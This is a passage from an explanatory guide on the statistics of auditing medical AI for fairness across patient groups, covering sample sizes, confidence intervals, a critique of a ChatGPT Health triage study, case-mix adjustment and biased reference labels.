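If a model gets 16 of 20 cases right, its measured accuracy is 80%, plus or minus 17.5 points, or roughly 62% to 98%. At the same accuracy, the margin would be 5.5 points with 200 cases and 1.8 points with 2,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

The formula assumes that the cases resemble a random sample of the patients the network cares about. It is also unreliable for small groups with scores near 0% or 100%. If the chatbot got all 20 cases right, the formula would give 100% with a margin of error of zero. Wilson's interval, which Bissoto and colleagues used for their chest X-ray classifier, would instead give 84% to 100%.

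### The interval around a gap

For the difference between two groups, the uncertainties combine:

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

Suppose the chatbot is right in 90% of the network's other 480 cases. The gap is then 10 points, with an interval from −8 to 28 points, so the chatbot could be much less accurate for older patients or slightly more accurate. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 older patients, so adding thousands of younger ones would hardly narrow the interval.

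The separate intervals for two groups can overlap even when the interval for the gap between them excludes zero, so dismissing a gap because of overlap, as people sometimes do, is too strict. With 150 cases in each group and scores of 90% and 80%, the separate intervals are 85% to 95% and 74% to 86%, which overlap, but the interval for the gap is 2 to 18 points.

### The number needed to detect a gap

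Before collecting cases, an evaluator can calculate how many a test will need. The calculation requires the size of gap worth detecting and the test's power, which is the chance that it will detect a gap of that size if one exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The number of cases in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For 90% against 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196 cases per group. Smaller gaps cost far more:

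| Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | about 60 |
| 90% | 80% | about 196 |
| 90% | 85% | about 680 |
| 90% | 88% | about 3,800 |

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this calculation.

If group B makes up 5% of the patients and the evaluator samples at random, finding 196 group B patients takes about 3,900 cases. About 130 would be enough, because the sample would include so many group A patients for comparison, and finding 130 takes about 2,600 cases. Sensitivity is measured only on ill patients, so if one patient in ten is ill, finding 196 ill patients from group B takes about 39,000 cases.

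Few medical tests are that large. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran a fairness audit on synthetic patient records with known gaps between groups. Detecting a 5-point gap required roughly 8,000 patients per group, but the median subgroup had 308.

Checking many groups further raises the number of cases each one needs. In 20 subgroup comparisons with no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the comparisons are independent. Bissoto and colleagues addressed this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, detecting a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy takes about 373 cases per group instead of 196.

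### Oversampling and reweighting

An evaluator needs far fewer cases when sampling a set number from each group. Instead of drawing 3,900 cases at random, the network could draw 196 from group B and 196 from everyone else, 392 in total. The comparison between groups would still have 80% power.

The overall score then needs reweighting. With scores of 90% and 80%, the plain average is 85%, while the average weighted by each group's real share is

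(95% × 90%) + (5% × 80%) = 89.5%

Each group A case counts 19 times as much as each group B case. This raises the overall score's margin of error to 4.0 points, compared with 3.0 for a random sample of the same size. The loss of precision is small and worth accepting to get a usable group score.

The reduction is even larger for sensitivity. The evaluator can pick 196 ill patients from each group and score 392 cases instead of 39,000, then add healthy patients to measure specificity. But the available records must contain enough ill patients from each group. If a hospital sees 10,000 patients a year, 5% of them belong to group B, and 10% of group B are ill, it gets 50 suitable group B cases a year and needs about four years of records to reach 196.

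### Combined subgroups

*AI Triage in Primary Care* argues that testing by age or ethnicity alone is insufficient, because an older patient from an ethnic minority who also faces a language barrier may be at greater risk than any one of those attributes suggests. But each added attribute shrinks the group. In the clinic network, 30% of expected users are asking about a patient aged 65 or over, and 20% write in Spanish. If the two are unrelated, 6% of users are in both groups, and 3% if the patient must also be a woman. Finding 196 cases in that 3% by random sampling takes about 6,500 cases, or 65,000 if the network wants to measure sensitivity for an illness that affects one in ten, because all 196 must then have the illness.

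Oversampling helps with combinations of traits too, but each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Four age bands, two sexes, five ethnic groups and three levels of fluency make 120 combinations, which would require 23,520 cases at 196 each. An evaluator would do better to name the few combinations that matter most and collect enough cases for those.

Some groups are too small for any result to be convincing. Suppose a classifier misses half of all tumors, and a subgroup contains four patients with tumors. Even if the classifier is no worse for that subgroup, it will miss all four about 6% of the time by chance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), researchers simulated a 15-point gap and detected it in about 9% of runs with 5 people in the group and about 95% with 120.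 They recommend calling an untestable group "unresolved", then collecting more data, merging it with similar groups, or examining how the system reaches its decisions.

### Many versions of the same illness

A program can turn one written vignette into 16 or 32 versions in seconds, but these don't count as 16 or 32 independent cases, because they all concern the same illness. A system that handles asthma badly may get all 16 versions of an asthma vignette wrong.

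Miller separates two sources of uncertainty in a score. Some cases are harder than others, and a model may answer the same case differently on another try. If each of n cases gets K answers,

variance of the score = (variance between cases + variance between answers to one case ÷ K) ÷ n

Collecting more answers per case shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where cases range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one four times halves the variance, and further repetition can never reduce it by more than two-thirds in total. By the same arithmetic, 60 cases answered 16 times each give about as precise an overall score as 160 cases answered once. Treating those 960 answers as separate cases would make the margin of error much too small.

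Treating related questions as independent can substantially understate uncertainty. Miller recalculated the uncertainty for Anthropic models on a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages, and got 1.9 times the figure obtained by treating all 2,500 versions as independent. For a reading test with several questions on each passage, the corrected figure was three times the uncorrected one. A set of translated medical cases needs the same correction. One way to make it is to resample whole questions together with all their paraphrases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

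Repetition is more useful for comparing versions of the same case, because the case's difficulty doesn't affect the comparison within a counterfactual pair. Several such pairs from one vignette show fairly precisely whether the label changes the advice for that illness, but not whether it does for others.

A paired test such as McNemar's detects a gap only from pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong. If three-quarters of those pairs favor one group, the test needs about 30 of them for 80% power. If one pair in ten differs this way, that means 300 pairs, far fewer than the 680 cases per group needed to detect a similar gap between unmatched patients. If one pair in 50 differs, it means 1,500 pairs.

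With a fixed number of answers, more vignettes with fewer versions of each are therefore usually better. For example, 960 answers would cover 480 vignettes in two versions each. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, used 9,368 vignettes from real emergency department records, balanced across five urgency levels and eight kinds of complaint. An overall score from that set would need reweighting, but the set covers far more illnesses than a few dozen invented cases can.

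### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* from January 9 to 11, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini. OpenAI has released several newer models since.

The ChatGPT Health study used 30 scenarios, each written with and without findings such as blood results, which made 60 vignettes. Each vignette had 16 versions, covering every combination of patient race (Black or white), patient sex, whether a friend made a misleading remark, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. ChatGPT Health answered each version once, giving 960 responses. It had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency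 department.

To compare under-triage by race, the researchers used only vignettes with a single correct answer in the two most urgent categories. That left 14 vignettes from seven scenarios, with 224 responses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged white patients in 16 of 112 responses (14.3%) and Black patients in 19 of 112 (17.0%).

The published odds ratio for under-triage, comparing Black patients with white patients, is 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53. The odds are the number of patients under-triaged divided by the number not under-triaged. Dividing the raw odds gives 1.23. The published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same case. At the two ends of the interval, the odds for Black patients are about half and more than seven times those for white patients. The researchers put the gap at between −8 and +14 percentage points.

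The supplementary tables show where the 35 cases of under-triage came from:

| Scenario | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Five other scenarios | 160 | 2 |
| All seven | 224 | 35 |

One asthma scenario therefore accounted for 80% of the errors. ChatGPT Health gave the same wrong advice in nearly every version of that scenario, so changing the patient's race could hardly make the advice worse.

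The whole gap between Black and white patients comes from diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the version of this vignette with blood results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of eight white patients and four of eight Black patients. The other 30 errors were split evenly between the two groups. The study's supplement quotes all five under-triaged responses to this vignette, each for a different patient. When each Black patient is matched to the white patient with the same sex and circumstances, the answers differ in three pairs, and in all three the Black patient got the less urgent advice.

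That pattern is worth following up, but three pairs would all differ in the same direction by chance 25% of the time. It takes at least six pairs, all in the same direction, to bring that probability below 5%. No more than nine of the 112 pairs can have differed, because the asthma scenario had only four correct answers and the other five scenarios had only two wrong answers in total. This is reasonable evidence that the label rarely changed the advice in these seven scenarios, but it is little evidence about the rest of urgent medicine.

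The prompt included the word "Black" for Black patients but gave no race for white patients. The test therefore compares patients labeled Black with patients of unstated race, and can't show how ChatGPT Health would have responded to patients labeled white.

### Three descriptions of one result

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this result differently in their abstract and results section, but both descriptions are consistent with the data. In the abstract, they report no significant effects of race, sex or barriers to care, but add that the intervals "did not exclude clinically meaningful differences". In the results section, they describe the data as "precluding definitive conclusions about demographic equity".

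They go further in their discussion, crediting ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases" that earlier studies had found in general-purpose models. They suggest that the product may have safeguards those models lack. The result can't support that, because it is compatible with 14 more under-triaged Black patients in every 100. They also say that the point estimates "provide useful bounds", but a point estimate is a single value, and the interval that does provide bounds is wide.

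The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that the researchers understood the problem. When one reviewer called the "lack of effect of race and gender" notable, the researchers replied that the result did not rule out meaningful under-triage of Black patients, and that the wide interval reflected "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". Yet their reply also contains the sentence about resistance to bias, which stayed in the published paper.

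Another reviewer objected that only four vignettes were emergencies. The researchers agreed that the sample was small and added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly in all 128 responses. In the second round, the same reviewer argued that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its answers. That is right about overall accuracy but less fair to the comparison by race, because finding that a label doesn't change the answer is also a result, although it covers very few illnesses.

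Two summaries of the study leave out the caveats. epocrates' summary for clinicians, *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, reports no significant effects of race or gender and doesn't mention the intervals. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), mentions that the researchers varied race and gender but gives no result for either.

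In a later replication, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original prompts for the 60 vignettes, without the variations, to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 48 responses to the four emergency vignettes, 8 under-triaged the patient, all on asthma without test results. They also ran all 16 versions of that vignette on GPT-5.2, which recommended emergency care every time, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so once. Because GPT-5.2 made no errors, no pairs differed, and the vignette can't reveal a racial gap in that model's under-triage.

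As models improve and make fewer mistakes, tests of those mistakes will need more cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses about breathing problems, or 8%. Even if each response concerns a separate case, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 19%. An evaluator would need about 255 high-risk cases from each group to detect a difference between under-triage rates of 8% and 16%.

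### A subgroup table with a warning label

Stinard (2026) is more open about the small sample in *ClinicalBench*, which has 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Stinard used it to compare Claude Opus 4.6's answers without the records to its answers with a system that retrieves relevant facts from them.

The main comparison shows that a small test can be enough when the effect is large. Two outside physicians rated paired answers to 50 questions and jointly judged the model right on 12 without the retrieved records and 23 with them. Only the 19 questions where the result differed affect the significance test. Of these, 15 favored retrieval and 4 favored the model alone. If retrieval made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 1.9% of the time.

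The comparison by race is much weaker. With retrieval, accuracy was 71.7% on questions about white patients and 61.8% on questions about non-white patients, a gap of 9.9 points. Treating every question as independent gives an interval for the gap of about −1 to 20 points. But the 110 questions about non-white patients concern only ten people, and answers about the same person's record are likely to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where the answers about each patient are all right or all wrong, the interval would be −24 to 44 points. The true uncertainty is somewhere between these two.

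Stinard calls the subgroup comparisons "severely underpowered" and publishes them for transparency. He says the gap in this sample could be real or due to chance, and treats it as a reason to investigate further. Physicians also judged 56% of the reference answers they audited to be defective, so the two accuracy figures are uncertain too.

### Showing that any gap is small enough

A developer who wants to claim that a system works equally well for two groups needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test for a difference can easily miss a gap when the sample is small. Equivalence testing requires evidence that any gap falls within a set margin, so a small sample makes the claim harder to support.

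The evaluator first chooses the largest gap that would be acceptable, called the margin, and then runs the test. The system passes if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. With a margin of 5 points in either direction, the possible outcomes look like this (the first three intervals are invented):

| 95% interval for the gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | Any gap is small enough to accept |
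| 1 to 4 | There is a gap, but it is small enough to accept |
| 6 to 14 | The gap is too large |
| −8 to 14 (ChatGPT Health, by race) | Unresolved |

The first and last rows would both count as "no significant difference", while the second would count as a significant difference even though the system passes.

The margin should reflect what a gap would do to patients. If older patients send the clinic network 2,000 questions a year, a 5-point gap means 100 extra wrong answers. That may be tolerable for questions about opening hours and vaccines but not for chest pain. The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could choose one wide enough to pass. The study of drift in language models mentioned above sets its margin in advance, and also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method doesn't find a difference where none exists.

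Equivalence takes more cases than detecting a gap of the same size as the margin. If the system is truly 90% accurate for both groups, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ margin²

The 1.28 replaces 0.84 because both ends of the interval must fall inside the margin. A margin of 5 points requires about 760 cases per group, and a margin of 2 points about 4,700. If the developer only needs to show that accuracy isn't much lower for group B, only one end of the interval must fall inside the margin, and about 565 cases per group are enough for a margin of 5 points.

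Counterfactual pairs can greatly reduce these numbers, because here pairs with matching answers also count as evidence that the gap is small. If the answers differ in 6% of pairs, equally often in each direction, about 250 pairs, each from a separate vignette, would meet the 5-point margin. Passing would show that changing the label makes little difference to the advice, but the network would still need cases from real older patients to learn whether the chatbot understands what they write.

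## Why group scores can mislead: case difficulty, disease rates and wrong reference answers

Suppose the clinic network now has 800 test cases about older patients and 800 about younger ones, sampled fairly from its users. Its chatbot gets 88% of the younger patients' cases right and 77.5% of the older patients'. With this many cases, chance can't explain the gap, but the chatbot may still handle similar cases equally well in both groups. Two groups can also have the same score when the chatbot is worse at similar cases in one of them.

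### Case difficulty

In this example, the chatbot is right in 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, whatever the patient's age. Older patients simply have more hard cases:

| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | Share of hard cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 95% | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| Older patients | 95% | 60% | 50% | 77.5% |

Case-mix adjustment means recalculating the scores as if both groups had the same mix of cases. If the evaluator weights the younger patients' cases so that hard ones carry half the weight, their score also becomes 77.5% and the gap disappears. Publishing the scores for each level of difficulty as well is safer, because the adjusted gap can depend on the mix chosen. A system that is 2 points worse for one group on easy cases and 20 points worse on hard ones has an adjusted gap of 5.6 points if 20% of cases are hard, and 11 points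 if half are.

Adjusting for tumor size can also reveal a gap. Suppose uninsured patients see a doctor later, when more of their tumors are large and easy to spot. Only a fifth of their tumors are small, compared with half of insured patients' tumors. A detector catches 95% of large tumors and 60% of small ones in insured patients, but 85% and 47.5% in uninsured patients. Its overall sensitivity is 77.5% in both groups, although it does worse for uninsured patients at each size.

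In the chatbot example, adjusting for case difficulty removes the gap from the table, but 225 of every 1,000 older patients still get a wrong answer, compared with 120 of every 1,000 younger ones. Whether the adjusted figure is reassuring depends on why the cases are hard. If they are hard because the chatbot makes more mistakes when a message lists more than four drugs, the difficulty comes from a fault that the developer could fix and that affects older people most.

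Evaluators should therefore define difficulty before they see the system's results, and should not base it on the system's own errors. Tumor size is a good measure, while doctors' accuracy is less reliable. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* reports that physicians' accuracy was four percentage points lower on images of dark skin than on images of light skin. If an evaluator calls a case hard whenever doctors get it wrong, some cases will count as hard because doctors have had too little practice with dark skin, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the same weakness in a system.

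Sometimes nobody knows in advance which cases are hard. Bissoto and colleagues used an algorithm to search for groups of similar cases on which a medical imaging model did badly. The performance gaps between the groups it found were significantly larger than those between the usual demographic groups. Such a search will also pick out some groups on which the model did badly only by chance, so an evaluator needs to confirm the results on cases that the search didn't use.

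Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tried case-mix adjustment on real images in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained DenseNet-121, the network from the earlier study of missed disease, on the Stanford and Boston collections. In each collection, they set one cut-off for all patients so that the network wrongly labelled about 20% of those with a disease "no finding". Then they drew new test sets from the same images, with equal numbers from each racial group and similar ages and disease rates across the groups.

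| | White, original | Black, original | White, adjusted | Black, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labeled "no finding", Stanford | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly labeled "no finding", Boston | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, Stanford | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, Boston | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

The adjustment almost removed the gap in the first two rows. A change in the disease rate alone can't do that, because these rows count only patients with a disease. Age and the mix of illnesses are more likely causes. Black patients in the Stanford collection were five to eight years younger on average than patients in the other groups, and fewer of their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs.

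The gap in detecting fluid remained, so those differences don't explain it. In Boston, the AUC was about the same for Black and white patients, which suggests the shared cut-off caused the gap there. At Stanford, it was slightly lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87 after adjustment), so the network also seems to have been a little worse at recognizing the condition in Black patients.

Glocker and colleagues conclude that the "no finding" gap at Stanford came mainly from the makeup of the test set rather than from bias in the network. But they also say such a gap would matter in a clinic because it would mean more missed disease in some groups. Black patients at Stanford faced the unadjusted error rate of 23%.

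### Disease rates

Like the tumor detectors' F1, some other measures change with the share of patients who are ill. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | 20% ill | 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 180 of 200 | 45 of 50 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Chance that a flagged person is ill | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |
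| Chance that a cleared person is healthy | 720 of 740 (97%) | 855 of 860 (99%) |

The third row, the positive predictive value, is much lower in the second group because there are more healthy people to flag by mistake and fewer ill people to find. The classifier is fair by sensitivity and specificity, which are the same in both groups. But a positive result is far less reliable for the second group, and a negative result is slightly more reliable.

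Plain accuracy also changes with the disease rate. The X-ray classifier in the first worked example was 88% accurate when 20% of patients were ill, but it would be 93% accurate in a group where 5% were ill.

The effect can be large. *Wound imaging software and digital platform to assist review of surgical wounds* tests a program that reads patients' smartphone photographs after an operation. Its sensitivity for detecting stitches or staples was 86% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, and its specificity was 86% and 84%. These gaps are modest, but the positive predictive value was 68% on light skin and 49% on dark skin. The published figures imply that about 26% of the light-skin cases had stitches or staples, against 16% of the dark-skin cases. If the dark-skin rate had also been 26%, the positive predictive value for dark skin would have been about 63%. So roughly 14 points of the 19-point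 gap come from the difference in how common stitches or staples were, and 5 from the program's lower accuracy on dark skin.

A developer can't simply equalize every measure across the two groups. The classifier would need a specificity of about 98% in the second group to raise its positive predictive value to 69% without losing sensitivity. A stricter cut-off would raise the specificity but miss more ill people, so the two groups would no longer have equal sensitivity.

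*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes two common definitions of fairness. Equalized odds requires equal sensitivity and specificity across groups. Calibration requires that people who get the same prediction have the same chance of being ill, regardless of group. It is mathematically impossible to meet both except in special cases, such as when the system never makes a mistake or the groups have the same disease rate, so better engineering won't remove the conflict. The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a score for predicting whether prisoners would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica called it discriminatory because it violated equalized odds, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was calibrated.

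The choice of measure should depend on what happens after the result. If a positive result leads to a cheap repeat blood test, false alarms do little harm and equal sensitivity across groups matters most. If it leads to surgery, patients in a group where two-thirds of positive results are wrong have good reason to object, even if the classifier is equally sensitive in every group.

### Wrong reference answers

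So far the reference answers have been correct. In medical records, they often come from a doctor's diagnosis, and doctors miss illness more often in some groups than in others. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people in group B are ill, but their doctors have diagnosed only 60. The records list the other 40 as healthy. The first system in this table repeats the doctors' judgments exactly. The second catches 90% of the ill people, diagnosed or not, and raises no false alarms:

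| | Sensitivity against the records | Specificity against the records | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that repeats the doctors | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Better system | 90% | 96% | 90% |

An evaluator with only the records would choose the first system. If doctors had diagnosed 90 of the 100 ill people in group A, the first system would also get perfect scores there, and a report by group would show no gap between the groups. The system would actually miss 10% of the ill people in group A and 40% in group B.

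Diabetes is a real example, because people who have it but rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes from a patient's age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. The model underestimated the risk of actually having diabetes in every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

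Faulty reference answers in training don't always produce a faulty system. In an experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabeled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy in sets of medical images. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on correct labels. When a patient's group was hard to tell from the image, the altered labels did not significantly reduce accuracy, because the models learned what the disease looks like from the other group. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell for the mislabeled group. An evaluator with only the altered labels could not have made this comparison and would have counted some of the models' correct answers as false alarms.

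Errors in the reference answers can also make a fair system look unfair. If the reference answers are wrong for 5% of group A's cases and 15% of group B's, a system that is always right will score 95% and 85%. Software that extracts labels from written reports also makes errors. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that in a check of CheXpert's labels against radiologists' annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76. Reweighting can't correct wrong reference answers, so somebody has to review the cases again.

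### When cost stood in for health

The best-known case of a wrong reference answer comes from an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as visits with dedicated nurses. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict the next year's health care costs.

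Black and white patients with the same risk score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Reporting these results by group would have revealed no problem, even with a larger or more representative sample.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with patients' health. At the score where the hospital automatically selected people for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. This gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less access to care, and perhaps less trust in it, so scores that accurately predicted cost underestimated their need. In a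 simulation that removed the difference in health at the cut-off, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Counts of diagnosed illnesses can be too low for people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also checked blood pressure and laboratory results. They found that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

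They also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. This table describes the 3% of patients that each ranked highest:

| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
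| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three choices are defensible and do similarly well on the usual measures, but the last selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the first. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

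*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains that a stand-in becomes dangerous when its difference from the real target isn't random. If cost had understated everyone's needs equally, it would have been a noisy but much fairer measure.

### Automated graders and panels of doctors

Chatbot tests can have the same fault, although their reference answers are rubrics rather than diagnoses. Suppose an older woman writes that she is exhausted and feels sick, and the author of the rubric hasn't thought of a heart attack. A chatbot that tells her to rest gets full marks. A language model that grades from this rubric will repeat the omission thousands of times. If the model also writes the rubric, it may have the same gaps as the chatbot because both learned from the same kind of text, so their agreement would be poor evidence that either is right. A grader can also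 be stricter with one group's answers than another's, as happened between languages in *HealMed*.

A panel of doctors has a similar weakness if its members all trained in the same few countries. For example, a Bolivian man living in Madrid who has heart failure needs a blood test for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in parts of Latin America that can cause heart failure. Five cardiologists who have never treated Chagas disease could all agree on a reference answer that leaves the test out. Their agreement would make the answer seem reliable, and a chatbot that recommended the test might lose marks for unnecessary testing.

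Specialists can also make the same mistakes as each other. In the study of skin images mentioned above, board-certified dermatologists were five points less accurate on dark skin, and a majority vote won't correct a mistake that most of them make. There is little evidence on how common this is. In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) report that their search on June 1, 2026 found 3,724 articles, but only 16 met their requirements for comparing doctors' accuracy across skin tones against an established diagnosis.

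The best protection is a reference answer that doesn't depend on the judgment in question, such as a biopsy, a blood test or what happened to the patient later. Even these have gaps, since doctors don't biopsy lesions that don't worry them. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) offers an easier check, comparing a classifier's "no finding" scores with facts from the hospital record, such as how long the patient stayed. If one group stays longer than another at the same score, the labels may be missing illness in that group. But this assumes that equally ill patients stay equally long, which isn't true if some go home early because they can't pay.

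An evaluator can also ask new experts, including some who know the group's illnesses well, to review the same number of cases from each group without seeing the original answers. The sample must include patients recorded as healthy, because any missed illness will be among them.

### What Pfohl and colleagues ask for

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that group scores would usually differ even for the best possible model, tested on representative data with correct outcomes. That model would give each patient's true risk given the available information, but its average performance would still vary because the groups differ in age, exposure to hazards or rates of illness. Unequal scores therefore don't prove that a model is bad, and forcing them to be equal could make it worse.

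They ask evaluators to state their causal assumptions, meaning their view of why the groups' data differ. The assumption determines which comparison is fair. These are the four simple cases they analyze, with invented examples:

| Assumption | Example | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded characteristics differ, but the same characteristics mean the same risk | One group is older, but risk at each age is equal | The characteristics |
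| One group is ill more often, but ill patients look alike in both | An outbreak of pneumonia in one town | Whether the patient is ill |
| The same recorded characteristics mean different risks | One group worked with asbestos, which the records omit | Neither is enough |
| Illness is equally common but looks different | A rash on light and dark skin | Neither is enough |

The chatbot example fits the first row, with difficulty as the characteristic. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity fits the second row. Those two measures are the right ones to compare there, provided the model doesn't use the patient's group. In the last two rows, a model generally needs the patient's group as an input to predict as well as possible. Its average performance will still differ between groups, but an evaluator can check whether patients with the same predicted risk turn out to be ill equally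 often in both, as they should.

To hold something constant, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole test set to resemble one group. Each patient's weight is the probability that someone with those characteristics belongs to the group. The evaluator then calculates

unexplained difference = the group's actual score − the score of the whole test set, reweighted to resemble the group

For the older patients in the chatbot example, both scores are 77.5%, so the difference is zero and case difficulty accounts for the gap.

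In simulations with 20,000 test cases for each assumption, the method generally gave the results that the theory predicts. The researchers also tried it on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, where nobody knows the true causes. People's recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups when a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted whether someone had public health insurance. For the insurance predictions, adding a person's group to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

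Neither plain group scores nor the reweighted comparison can account for patients missing from the records unless the evaluator knows or assumes why they are missing.

### The case for plain group scores

The best argument for reporting a simple score for each group is that anyone can check it, whereas causal assumptions are hard to verify. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) supports causal methods but acknowledges that data alone generally can't identify the right causal model, because several models can fit the same data. A developer who dislikes a gap between groups can therefore adjust for age, then for other illnesses, then for image quality, until the gap disappears. The simple score leaves less room for this, and it describes what patients in the group experience.

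The adjusted comparison is also least reliable when a system fits a small group badly, which is when it matters most. Real systems often do this, but Pfohl and colleagues reason mainly about the best possible model, and they acknowledge that their method can't always separate a poor fit from a real difference between groups. For example, a system that gives useless advice to everyone over 80 will pass a comparison that adjusts for age, because its advice to them is equally useless in every group. The group with the largest share of people over 80 will still get bad advice most often, and its plain score will be lower.

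*One Size Fits None* (2025), which examines several medical prediction tasks, argues that evaluators should test a system on each subgroup before it enters clinical use, so that clinicians can allow for the differences and developers can work on them. On this view, a gap is a reason to investigate, and evaluators can report it without knowing its cause.

That answers the objection to unequal scores better than the objection to equal ones. People look for a cause when they see a gap, but a plain report would show no problem for either the uninsured patients with large tumors or the patients whose illness was never recorded. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using their method alongside plain group scores, so the dispute is mostly about how much to conclude from the plain scores alone. An evaluator can publish the plain scores first and then the adjusted ones, choosing the adjustment variables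 before the test and giving a reason for each. Both sets of scores still depend on the reference answers. If the hospital in the cost study had adjusted for every characteristic in its records, it would still have been comparing its patients' predicted costs with their actual costs.

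## What to report, what regulators require, and how to judge a fairness claim

Readers can interpret plain and adjusted scores only if the report also describes the test cases. Research papers now commonly include some of this information, but the law seldom requires it.

### What a report should contain

The table gives an invented example for the clinic network's chatbot, after the network has written more cases about patients aged 65 or over:

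| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, full prompt, settings and dates of the test |
| Target population | The network's patients, and parents asking about a child; 30% of users ask about someone aged 65 or over, 20% write in Spanish |
| Attributes | Age as stated in the message; fluency as rated by two language teachers; insurance from the clinic's register |
| Independent cases, 65 or over | 200 vignettes (each also has a second wording, which doesn't add to the count) |
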